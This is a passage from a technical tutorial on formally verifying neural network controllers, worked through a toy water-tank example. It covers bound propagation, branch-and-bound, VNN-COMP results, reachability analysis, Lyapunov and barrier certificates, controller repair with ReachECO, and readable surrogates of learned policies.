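Each term on the right is smallest at one end of its range, so the minimum over the box is

Σ [max(aᵢ, 0)·lᵢ + min(aᵢ, 0)·hᵢ] + b

In the tank's network, ReLU(x) has the coefficient −1.2 and gets its upper line, (x + 1)/2. ReLU(−x) has the coefficient 0.8 and gets its lower line, −αx. This gives

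u + x ≥ −0.6(x + 1) − 0.8αx + x = (0.4 − 0.8α)x − 0.6

With α = 0, the coefficient of x is 0.4 and the minimum, at x = −1, is −1. With α = 0.5, x drops out and the minimum rises to −0.6. α,β-CROWN makes this kind of adjustment automatically for every neuron, which is what the "α" in its name refers to. The same calculation for the upper limit gives 0.4. A single pass of linear bounds therefore proves that u + x stays below 0.5, but not that it stays above −0.5.

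### Branch-and-bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the region and bound each part separately. If it splits the tank's range at x = 0, each neuron stays in one mode in each half, and its two bounding lines match the ReLU. The linear bounds are exact: −0.2x in the upper half and 0.2x in the lower half. Both range from −0.2 to 0, which proves the property, although interval arithmetic would still fail after the same split.

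| Method | Lowest u + x | Highest u + x |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2.2 | 1.8 |
| Intervals, split at zero | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| Linear bounds | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Linear bounds, split at zero | −0.2 | 0 |

As Li and colleagues describe it, α,β-CROWN usually begins by searching for a counterexample, following the gradient from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds for the whole box of inputs. If these don't prove the property, it cuts the box in half along one input, bounds both halves, discards any half where it has proved the property and cuts the others again. It can cut the longest side, but usually does better by choosing the input with the largest |aᵢ|(hᵢ − lᵢ), which affects the linear bound most. It also keeps searching for counterexamples in the smaller boxes. The tool is fast mainly because a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.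 If time runs out while boxes remain, the property is undecided.

Cutting the input ranges works well for controllers that use few measurements. Halving the range of each of five inputs once produces 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 colour values of a small image would produce 2³⁰⁷². For such networks, verifiers can split on the modes of neurons instead, as Reluplex does. Each split adds a condition, such as z ≥ 0, and the "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique for including these conditions in the linear bounds.

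### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The original design looked up its advice in a very large table. To save memory, researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table of an early prototype. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters, so all 45 fit into roughly 2.3 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. A network takes five inputs that describe the aircraft and the one it must avoid. It computes a score for each of the five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

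Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that a network never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The now-standard set has 186 problems, because four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

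Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of the three, PyRAT, took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45. The properties hold in 139 problems and fail in the other 47.

None of the ten properties mentions a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They worked backwards from collisions to find the situations that could lead to them. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight. They still found encounters that ended in a collision.

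This is consistent with the earlier proofs, because each property restricts a single advisory in some part of the input space, while a collision results from a sequence of advisories. In the tank example, suppose a different network computes u = −5x. It always drains the tank when the level is too high and fills it when the level is too low, and a verifier could prove this for every level. But its commands are too strong. The closed loop is x⁺ = −1.5x + w, so even without any disturbance, a deviation of 0.5 becomes −0.75 and then 1.125, which breaks the specification.

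Conversely, a failed property does not necessarily lead to a collision. In the 47 counterexamples, a network's scores differ from what the properties require, but later advisories might still keep the aircraft apart.

### What current verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition, which began in 2020, runs verifiers on the same problems with a time limit for each. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025, and settled 3,164 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

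A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple shows how much branch-and-bound contributes. It follows gradients to search for counterexamples, then computes linear bounds for the whole region without splitting it as branch-and-bound does. It settled 1,551 problems, about 46% of the total, and nearly two-thirds of those by finding a counterexample.

The following selection from the results that Ladner and colleagues report shows how α,β-CROWN did on networks of different sizes:

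| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Camera-based aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

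A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about it. Some VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel, so the region of inputs to check can be tiny even though the network is huge. Difficulty also depends on how many neurons can switch modes within that region. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that more of their neurons can switch while they still compute the same function, which makes the same properties harder to prove.

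These percentages don't show how often a verifier would succeed on an engineer's own network, because the people who propose benchmarks often remove easy problems. For one new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems with image classifiers that had been trained to be robust. With 1,000 seconds for each problem, it left only 5% undecided. He then chose 60 problems, favoring hard ones, and the tool settled 38 of them in the competition.

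Verification is more promising for controllers with few inputs and small networks, although the choice of tool matters. On the quadrotor benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems, while no other tool settled more than nine.

The problem in the taxiing benchmark is much the same as in the tank example. The controller uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway, and an earlier project had approximated the controller with a set of linear formulas. Each task is to prove that the network's output stays within a given distance of one formula's output in the region where that formula applies. The tools found 59 proofs and one counterexample.

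### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026, the organisers recorded 1,135 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an early prototype with a bug that garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58, while α,β-CROWN had one. Five of the thirteen tools had none.

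These counts may miss some false proofs. Running the network once exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a real counterexample or the correct answer is already known. In the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT lost no points there, though it had ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. The competition thus gives little evidence about whether ACT's proofs are all correct.

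Some benchmarks are designed to catch verifiers' errors. One consists of networks built from logic formulas with known answers, and SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect or unsupported answers on it. Another, SoundnessBench, contains networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN had its only bad result and NeuralSAT had eight.

Running a second verifier is a useful check if the two share little code, but some, for instance SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, use the same library for linear bounds. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

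### Rounding

Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The nearest 32-bit number to 1.2 is about 1.2000000477. If the tank's controller uses this value as its weight, u + x at x = 1 is −0.2000000477, slightly outside the range of −0.2 to 0 proved above. The difference has no practical effect on the water level, but the proof doesn't hold for the network that actually runs. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly weaker limit, such as −0.201. Some verifiers also account for rounding in their own calculations. PyRAT's developers say it does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

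The same network can also produce slightly different outputs on different machines. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one kind of hardware but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. With the tolerance, the number of recorded errors rose from 62 to 495. Most of these came from SobolBox, which relies on sample points and is not claimed to be sound, but NNV's count also rose from zero to 19 and PyRAT's from zero to two.

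Some of those "errors" may have been correct proofs, because a property that holds by a very small margin can fail once a tolerance is added. For 2026, the organisers stopped accepting any tolerance on inputs. If a counterexample's output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the details of how a computer runs the network.

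### Choosing what to prove

Many of the image benchmarks test whether small changes to an input can change the network's answer. These robustness properties are easy to specify for any number of inputs. For a controller, the equivalent property is that a small sensor error must not change the command much. This is useful to know, but a controller that always issued the same wrong command would also satisfy it.

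To prove that a command is right, engineers need an independent standard for what it should be. The ACAS Xu properties rely on human judgement about fairly clear situations and do not cover less clear ones. The taxiing benchmark and the tank example use simple formulas as the standard, so their proofs are only as useful as those formulas.

The region can be just as hard to choose. For a camera-based controller, a box of possible pixel values contains many images that no camera would record. The taxiing benchmark avoids this by attaching an image generator to the controller. The inputs are then the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. But such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so there is still a gap between simulation and reality.

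Until recently, the language for writing properties also limited what could be checked. The first version of VNN-LIB, the format that VNN-COMP uses, could not directly relate a network's input to its output, so the taxiing benchmark needed extra connections that copied the inputs to the output. A power-grid benchmark had the grid's equations built into the network because the format lacked sines and cosines. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can also express comparisons between two runs of the same network, such as monotonicity, which means that a larger input never leads to a smaller output. When the organisers included 50 monotonicity problems for the ACAS Xu networks, four tools found counterexamples to all of them.

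For most controllers, including the tank's, the important requirement is on the plant. To turn the limit on the water level into a limit on the command u, engineers need the equation for how the level responds to u. Any proof that the level stays within its range must include both that equation and the network.

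## Proving what the controlled system will do

Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can get into from a given set of starting states. It does this by passing the whole set of states through the network and the plant equation, which for the tank is x⁺ = x + 0.5u + w. If the reachable set contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers.

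### Following a set of states

Each round of the analysis has five parts:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, usually a box that gives each state variable a range.
2. Bound the commands that the network can issue in that box.
3. Use the plant equation to bound the states that those commands and any disturbance can lead to.
4. Enclose the result in a new box, enlarging it where the exact shape would take too long to compute.
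5. Check whether the new box overlaps the unsafe states, then start again from there.

The boxes must contain every state the plant could be in, but they may also contain states it can't reach. Finding no overlap with the unsafe states is therefore a proof of safety, while an overlap can be a false alarm.

Simple interval arithmetic produces such a false alarm for the tank. A command between −1.2 and 0.8 changes the level by −0.6 to 0.4. Adding the ranges for the level, the command's effect and the disturbance gives −1.7 to 1.5, which extends beyond the specification. As with the bounds on u + x, the calculation combines levels and commands that never occur together. The next round starts from this inflated range and widens it further.

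An exact calculation pairs each level with the command the controller gives at that level, so the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.4x + w when the level is too high and x⁺ = 0.6x + w when it is too low.

| Step | Interval arithmetic | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −1.7 to 1.5 | −0.7 to 0.5 |
| 2 | −2.7 to 2.28 | −0.52 to 0.3 |
| 3 | −4.17 to 3.46 | −0.412 to 0.22 |
| Long run | grows without limit | approaches −0.25 to 0.167 |

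The long-run limits are the values that stay the same from one step to the next. The lower limit satisfies L = 0.6L − 0.1, so L = −0.25, and the upper limit satisfies U = 0.4U + 0.1, so U is about 0.167.

Engineers can also remove the false alarm without an exact calculation. If they split the starting range into four 0.5-decimetre pieces and apply interval arithmetic to each, they get a next level between −0.9 and 0.8. Linear bounds on x + 0.5u give the exact range of −0.7 to 0.5 without splitting. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can compute such bounds because, as Li and colleagues explain, they accept the plant equation and the network as a single function.

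The first exact step already proves safety for all time. Every level between −1 and 1 leads to a level between −0.7 and 0.5, which is still between −1 and 1, so the same argument applies at every later step. A range that the closed loop never leaves once inside is called an invariant set. Without one, a reachability proof covers only the steps it has computed. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object that such proofs often cover only seconds of operation, while a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is.

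Boxes lose more precision when there are several state variables. Suppose a plant turns a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step without changing its size. An upright box around the turned square has twice its area, so drawing a new box at every step enlarges the area about 1,000-fold in ten steps. Tools can reduce the loss by computing several steps together and drawing a box only at the end, but each calculation then contains several copies of the network and takes longer.

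Controllers issue commands at intervals, but the plant moves continuously. A car that is clear of an obstacle at both ends of a one-second interval may have hit it in between. Rigorous verification tools therefore also compute a set that contains every state the plant could pass through between two commands.

### Working backwards from the target

Engineers can also start from the unsafe states and look for states that lead to them. In the tank, the level can exceed 1 at the next step only if 0.4x + 0.1 > 1, which requires a current level above 2.25. It can fall below −1 only from a level below −1.5. No permitted level is in either region, so this is a second proof that the range is safe.

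With disturbances, some states must reach a target, while others may or may not. Suppose the target is a deviation of at most 0.3. From any level between −0.33 and 0.5, the tank gets there in one step whatever the disturbance. From levels outside that range, as far out as −0.67 and 1, it gets there only under some disturbances. To prove that a plant avoids unsafe states, a tool must rule out every state that may reach them, so it can safely overestimate that set. To prove that a plant reaches its target, the tool can count only the states that must reach it, so any approximation of that set has to be an underestimate.

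*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines both directions. FABRIC computes most steps forwards from the starting states and the last few backwards from the target, then compares the two sets at the step where they meet. The researchers tested it on three benchmark plants, each with a small, medium and large network. The last two columns show how long it took to prove both that the plant reaches its goal and that it avoids the unsafe states.

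| Plant | State variables | Steps | Forwards only | FABRIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 20 | 2–3 seconds | 17–26 seconds |
| Car | 4 | 50 | 19–49 minutes | 9–13 minutes |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 | 1.6–2.0 hours | 3.0–4.1 hours |

FABRIC saved time overall only for the car. For the aircraft, it cut the time by about 40% when the only requirement was to avoid unsafe states, but working backwards from the goal took more time than it saved.

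The number of state variables only partly explains these times. The cart and the car both have four, yet with the small network a forward step took about 0.1 seconds for the cart and 26 seconds for the car. Network size mattered less. The large networks had four times as many neurons as the small ones, which added only 3% to the time for the aircraft's forward analysis but more than doubled the time for the car's.

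### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A certificate is a function of the state, V(x), with properties that, once checked, prove the system is stable or safe. These properties concern only a single step, so engineers don't need to follow sets of states through time.

A Lyapunov function proves stability and behaves like a store of energy that runs down. It has to meet three conditions:

- V is zero at the desired state.
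- V is positive everywhere else.
- V decreases at every step until the plant reaches the desired state.

For the tank without disturbances, V = x² works. It is zero at the set point and positive elsewhere. One step later its value is (0.4x)² = 0.16x² if the level was too high, or (0.6x)² = 0.36x² if it was too low. V therefore falls by at least 64% at each step, and the level approaches the set point.

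With disturbances, the last condition fails near the set point. For example, at x = 0, a disturbance of 0.1 raises V from 0 to 0.01. But V still decreases whenever the level is outside the range from −0.25 to 0.167, the same range that the reachable sets approached.

A verifier can check the decrease by treating the plant, the controller and V as one function and bounding V(x⁺) − V(x) over a region. Near the desired state both terms are close to zero, so Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance there. Even if V decreases throughout a box, the plant can still step out of it into unchecked states, so engineers certify a region of the form V(x) ≤ c that lies entirely inside the box. The plant can't leave this region because V decreases.

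A barrier function proves safety by assigning each state a value. All starting states have a value of at most b, all unsafe states have a value of at least some larger number a, and no step takes the plant from a value of at most b to one above b. For tank levels that start between −0.9 and 0.9, V = x² again works, with b = 0.81 and a = 1. After one step, the level is at most 0.64 from the set point, so V is at most about 0.41 and stays below b. Some engineers also use barrier conditions to filter commands during operation, which limits the controller's authority.

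In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) combine the two kinds to prove that a plant reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states on the way. They keep the thresholds a and b and require V to fall by at least a fixed amount ε at each step from any state outside the goal where V is at most b. The plant can never reach an unsafe state, because V would have to rise, and it must reach the goal, because V has a lower bound and can't keep falling.

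In the tank, suppose the goal is a deviation of at most 0.3. Outside this range, V = x² falls by at least 0.01 per step even with the worst disturbance. V is at most 0.81 at the start and 0.09 at the edge of the goal, so the level reaches the goal within 72 steps. The slowest real run takes six steps, so the certificate proves arrival but gives only a loose upper bound on the time. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after arrival, so it suits a docking spacecraft better than a tank.

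### Training with counterexamples

Few plants have a certificate as simple as x². For the rest, engineers can train a second neural network to serve as V. For each sampled state that should satisfy the decrease condition, the training program adds a penalty of

ReLU(δ + ε + V(x⁺) − V(x))

which is zero once V falls by at least ε plus a safety margin δ. Similar penalties cover the starting and unsafe states.

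A verifier then checks the conditions over the whole region. If it finds a counterexample, the engineers add it to the training data and train again. They repeat this until the verifier proves all the conditions. Some researchers skip the verifier and rely on ever larger samples, but Mandal and colleagues point out that this gives no rigorous guarantee.

Sometimes no certificate exists because the controller can't meet the goal. Suppose the tank's goal is a deviation of at most 0.2. At x = −0.22, a disturbance of −0.1 moves the level to −0.232, so V = x² rises. Training a different V can't help, because a steady disturbance of −0.1 holds the level near −0.25. Raising the network's weaker weight from 0.8 to 1.2 would help, since the deviation would then settle within 0.167. Mandal, Amir and colleagues, in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, therefore train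 the controller and the certificate together. They train the certificate alone for the first few rounds, so that the controller isn't trained against a certificate whose weights are still random. They also give counterexamples extra weight.

Both studies concern a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another. Its four state variables are its position and velocity in a plane. It has to reach a square of 0.7 metres around its target without exceeding a speed limit that falls as it approaches, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.2 metres per second at the target.

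The 2024 study produced verified certificates for both requirements and introduced two methods, filtering and composition, that make this easier. Filtering works because the goal and the unsafe states are simple to describe. A small program around the certificate network assigns a fixed low value to the goal and a fixed high value to the unsafe states. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, and the network only has to learn values for the remaining states. Composition covers a large region with a sequence of certificates that engineers train separately and verify together.

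The training study also tried several other methods on the same problem, including k-induction, which examines blocks of k steps. Mandal and colleagues considered every state where, along each axis, the spacecraft is within 25 metres of the target and moving at up to 0.2 metres per second. They proved that from any of these states, either the distance or the speed has dropped after at most 12 steps. Speed can't keep falling forever, so the spacecraft must eventually start to approach. The verifier split this region into 71 pieces, which took between 0.02 seconds and 72 minutes each and about 3.8 hours in total. The pieces near the target were the hardest. The proof doesn't establish that the spacecraft arrives, since it could start to approach and later turn away. Ruling that out would take a second proof, which they left for later.

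They obtained this result only after redesigning the controller. The original network had 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers, and the verifier found runs in which the spacecraft moved steadily away from a nearby target before turning round. They cut each layer to 20 neurons and changed the reward to favour a direct approach.

Their attempts at reachability analysis failed. In one, they divided the states into cells and mapped which cells could lead to which others. The map contained loops that never reached the target, and every cell had a path out of the region. Smaller cells produced longer loops. At least some of these paths were artefacts, because the map allowed the spacecraft to enter a cell at one point and leave it from another that it could not have reached.

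### Reusing a proof about a conventional controller

Control engineers have already proved the safety of many conventional strategies. Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, extends such a proof to a neural network. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which commands are allowed in each state without choosing among them.

For the tank, a command is safe if the next level stays within the range whatever the disturbance. This requires |x + 0.5u| ≤ 0.9, or equivalently

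−1.8 ≤ u + 2x ≤ 1.8

Any controller that stays within this envelope, whether it is a network, a PID controller or a person, keeps the level within the range forever. For the two-neuron network, u + 2x equals 0.8x when the tank is too full and 1.2x when the level is too low. This means u + 2x stays between −1.2 and 0.8, which is inside the envelope, so the network is always safe. The rule u = −5x gives u + 2x = −3x, which breaks the envelope for any deviation above 0.6.

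Checking the network involves one copy of it and no simulation of the plant, so it is a normal task for a network verifier. All reasoning about time is in the proof of the envelope.

Teuber and colleagues write envelopes in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with differential equations. It lets engineers prove safety between control decisions as well as at them. In their cruise-control example, a car follows another that drives at a constant speed. The envelope always allows full braking and allows other accelerations only under conditions on distance and speed that keep a collision avoidable. The method then has three steps:

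1. Engineers prove, with the help of a theorem prover, that the envelope prevents collisions over any number of control cycles. The proof supplies an invariant set.
2. A program converts the envelope into a formula that relates the car's state to the permitted accelerations.
3. A verifier proves that the network's output satisfies the formula in every state of the invariant set.

If all three succeed, the envelope would have allowed every decision the network makes, so the original safety proof covers the network too.

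The third step is difficult because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A companion method, Mosaic, splits the problem into linear ones and uses exact reasoning where the linear approximations are inconclusive. On a benchmark for vertical aircraft collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and found all regions containing counterexamples in others.

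VerSAILLE works best for plants whose safe behaviour engineers already understand well, such as cars and aircraft. For a distillation column, engineers might first have to build an envelope and prove it safe, which could be harder than checking the network.

### When a proof fails

A proof can fail because of a fault in the controller or in the analysis. If a simulation from the suspect states reproduces the violation, the controller is at fault, at least in the model. If it doesn't, engineers can tighten the bounds, for example by splitting the region into smaller pieces. They can also certify a smaller operating envelope and prevent the controller from acting outside it.

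If the fault is real and the region matters, engineers have to change the controller. Retraining adjusts weights that affect its commands in every region, so it can introduce new failures elsewhere. Blocking the last command before the violation leaves the rest of the controller unchanged, but may come too late to prevent it.

A cruise-control benchmark in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) shows how a controller's mistake can make a collision unavoidable several steps before it happens. The car receives a command every 0.1 seconds and can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far more than a real car could manage. If it is 17 metres behind the car ahead and closing at 50 metres per second, it can still avoid a collision, because full braking would take 50²/(2 × 100) = 12.5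 metres. But if the controller lets it coast for one step, the gap shrinks to 12 metres. Even with full braking from then on, the cars collide 0.4 seconds later, and no change to the last four commands could have prevented it.

### ReachECO

ReachECO, the repair method that Kresse and colleagues propose, traces a failure back to the decision that caused it. It begins with an ordinary reachability analysis. When a box of states leads to a violation, ReachECO tries other commands from that box. If none is safe, it goes back one step and looks for a command that leaves a safe continuation, repeating this towards the start as needed. In the example, it would go back to the point where the gap is 17 metres and replace coasting with full braking.

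ReachECO can build up a losing set of states from which none of the available commands can prevent a violation. Later searches can then skip these states. Repairs for different failures can conflict by requiring different commands in the same place, so a constraint solver looks for one set of changes that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO then repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

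Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends if the sets of commands and steps are finite and the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists. The procedure returns either a certified controller or "unknown". A repair may still exist when the result is "unknown", because ReachECO may have tried too few commands or used boxes that were too large.

The method covers only controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and issue one fixed command throughout each cell. For the tank, this would mean replacing the network's two sloping lines with a staircase. The restriction makes the analysis more precise, because the analysis can use the exact command for every box instead of bounding a network's output. It also allows local repairs, because changing the command in one cell leaves the others unchanged.

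Kresse and colleagues used differentiable weightless controllers, which learn by gradient methods like ordinary networks but run as circuits of lookup tables. They cite earlier results in which such controllers performed about as well as conventional networks on standard control tasks. An engineer who already has a conventional network would still have to train a new controller to use ReachECO.

They tested it on three benchmarks:

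| Benchmark | State variables | Starting region | Time | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | Gaps up to 100 m, cars approaching | 19 seconds on average | Commands in 12.6% of states |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 70–120 m along each axis, velocities up to 0.28 m/s | 15–65 minutes | 0 to 3,309 cells |
| Car with two obstacles | 4 | Square of 1 m, narrow ranges of heading and speed | 42 seconds | 39 cells |

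ReachECO certified all five repaired cruise controllers as safe for an unlimited time. Before the repair, each had collided in 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated runs. The repairs also raised their average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. When the losing set was supplied in advance, the average time fell from 19 seconds to 2, and the share of states with changed commands fell to 8.2%. Retraining the controllers on counterexamples, also with the losing set supplied, took 25 seconds and changed the commands in 97% of states. Another local patching method changed the commands in only 1.2% of states in a conventional network, but the patched network could not be certified because the available verifier couldn't handle it.

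The docking result is the most impressive because reachability analysis had failed on the same problem before. No entry in a 2025 verification competition had certified the docking benchmark's full starting region, but ReachECO certified three controllers for a larger region, following the spacecraft for more than 850 steps. One controller needed no changes and failed only in some simulations that started outside the certified region. Another had failed in about a quarter of simulated runs from inside the region, and ReachECO repaired it by changing fewer than one in 100,000 of its cells.

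The third benchmark is harder to interpret. The original controller avoided both obstacles in all 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Having no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, so the analysis may have detected a rare failure that the simulations missed, or it may have raised a false alarm because its boxes were too large. Kresse and colleagues can't tell which, but changing 39 cells was enough for a proof.

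Long searches still take a lot of computation. For cruise control with gaps of up to 30 metres, ReachECO took 163 seconds on average when the only losing states it could use were the collisions themselves, and 3 seconds when it had the complete losing set. Each benchmark also needs its own bounds on how the plant moves between commands. Kresse and colleagues derived these bounds with help from generative AI and then checked them. An error in the bounds would invalidate the certificates.

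### Exactness and dimension

Better software will not remove every "unknown". Many controlled plants are hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, such as a valve that opens at a certain pressure. For sufficiently general hybrid systems, exact reachability is undecidable, which means no program can always determine in finite time whether the system can reach a given state. Tools therefore have to overestimate the set of reachable states, accept only certain kinds of plant, or sometimes return no answer.

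The amount of computation required is the more immediate obstacle. The number of boxes multiplies with each state variable, as it does with each network input. Dividing each variable into ten ranges gives 10,000 boxes for four variables and a million for six. Reachability tools need to examine only the boxes that the plant can enter. Certificates don't require following boxes through time, but a verifier still has to check their conditions throughout a region with one dimension per state variable. The plants in the studies above have between two and six state variables, while a detailed model of a distillation column has many more because it includes temperatures and compositions at every level.

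### The plant model in the proof

All of these proofs are about equations, so they hold for the real plant only to the extent that the equations describe it accurately. The equations for the docking spacecraft are a linear approximation of orbital motion, and the three plant models on which Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO include no disturbances.

The proofs also assume the controller knows the true state. Suppose the tank's sensor can be wrong by 0.05 decimetres. The network's steepest slope is 1.2, so the command can be off by 0.06 and the next level by 0.03. An engineer can account for this error by raising the limit on the disturbance from 0.1 to 0.13. When software estimates the state from a camera image, the error is much harder to bound, because it depends on light, weather and whatever else is in view.

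The same approach can cover part of the error in the plant model. Akinwande and colleagues include a set of possible disturbances in their equations, and engineers can enlarge this set to cover model errors as well. For example, the pump might change the level by anything from 0.4 to 0.6 decimetres per unit of command instead of exactly 0.5. The network's commands never exceed 1.2 in size within the permitted range, so the resulting error is at most 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12 decimetres. Adding the original disturbance of up to 0.1 gives a limit of 0.22.

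| Limit on the disturbance | Range after one step | Long-run range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.7 to 0.5 | −0.25 to 0.167 |
| 0.22 | −0.82 to 0.62 | −0.55 to 0.367 |
| 0.4 | −1 to 0.8 | −1 to 0.667 |
| 0.6 | −1.2 to 1 | no proof |

The tank remains provably safe with the uncertain pump, but the guaranteed long-run range more than doubles. Much of this increase is unnecessary, because the error reaches 0.12 only for the largest command, and commands near the set point are small. If the engineer puts the pump's uncertain strength directly into the plant equation, the long-run range is only −0.31 to 0.21. This requires knowing where the error comes from, which a general limit on disturbances does not. But a limit set too high can make a good controller impossible to certify, or lead engineers to choose a more cautious one that performs worse.

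A proof that assumes too small a limit on disturbances does not apply when larger ones occur. Demand surges in the earlier tests reached 0.6, but this controller can tolerate only 0.4. A completely stuck valve is worse because commands have no effect, so even small disturbances can add up until the tank overflows. A verifier cannot determine the right limit for a particular tank, so engineers have to estimate it from measurements of the plant.

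## Readable surrogates of the learned policy

A policy surrogate is a simpler, readable model, such as a short formula or a set of if-then rules, that imitates a learned policy. For the tank, u = −x is a natural surrogate for the two-neuron network. Engineers can replace the network with the formula, and then whatever they learn about the formula applies directly to the controller running the plant. They can also keep the network running and use the formula to explain it. Findings about the formula then apply to the network only as far as the engineers know the formula's fidelity, which is how closely the two agree.

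### A one-line surrogate for the tank

If u = −x replaces the network, the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + w. From any permitted level, the next level is within 0.6 of the set point, and in the long run it stays within 0.2. With the network, x can reach −0.7 after one step and −0.25 in the long run. By the specification alone, the formula is slightly better, and an engineer could reasonably discard the network.

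Suppose the network stays in charge. An engineer who analyses the formula and ignores the difference would conclude that the level settles within 0.2 of the set point, which is false. To get a correct result, let e be the network's command minus the formula's, so that u = −x + e and

x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5e + w

The network verifier proved that e lies between −0.2 and 0 at every permitted level. The term 0.5e then adds between −0.1 and 0, and together with w it acts as one disturbance between −0.2 and 0.1. After one step from anywhere in the permitted range, the level is between −0.7 and 0.6, still within that range, so the tank is safe for all time. The long-run limits are −0.4 and 0.2, found by solving L = 0.5L − 0.2 for the lower limit and U = 0.5U + 0.1 for the upper.

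This is wider than the true range of −0.25 to 0.167 because the calculation lets e take its worst value, −0.2, at any level, although e reaches that value only at the edges. For levels between −0.4 and 0.2, e is never below −0.08. Repeating the calculation with this limit narrows the final range to −0.28 to 0.2.

A looser bound on e gives a weaker result, and eventually none:

| Proved bound on e | Range after one step | Long-run range |
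|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0 | −0.7 to 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| −0.6 to 0.4 | −0.9 to 0.8 | −0.8 to 0.6 |
| −1.2 to 1.0 | −1.2 to 1.1 | no proof |

Average agreement can't replace such a bound. Another network might issue exactly u = −x except at levels between −1 and −0.98, where it issues u = −1, draining the tank instead of filling it. Averaged evenly over the permitted range, its commands would differ from the formula's by 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the two-neuron network. Recordings of normal operation would show no difference, because a level that starts near the set point stays within 0.2 of it. But if the level were at −0.99, this network would take it to −1.49 in one step.

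### Extracting a decision tree with VIPER

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests that lead to a command. A tree for the tank might first test whether x is above 0.5 and, if so, drain at −1. If not, it tests whether x is below −0.5 and, if so, fills at 1. Otherwise it does nothing. This tree has five nodes (two tests and three commands), and anyone can check by hand that it keeps the level within 0.6 of the set point in the long run.

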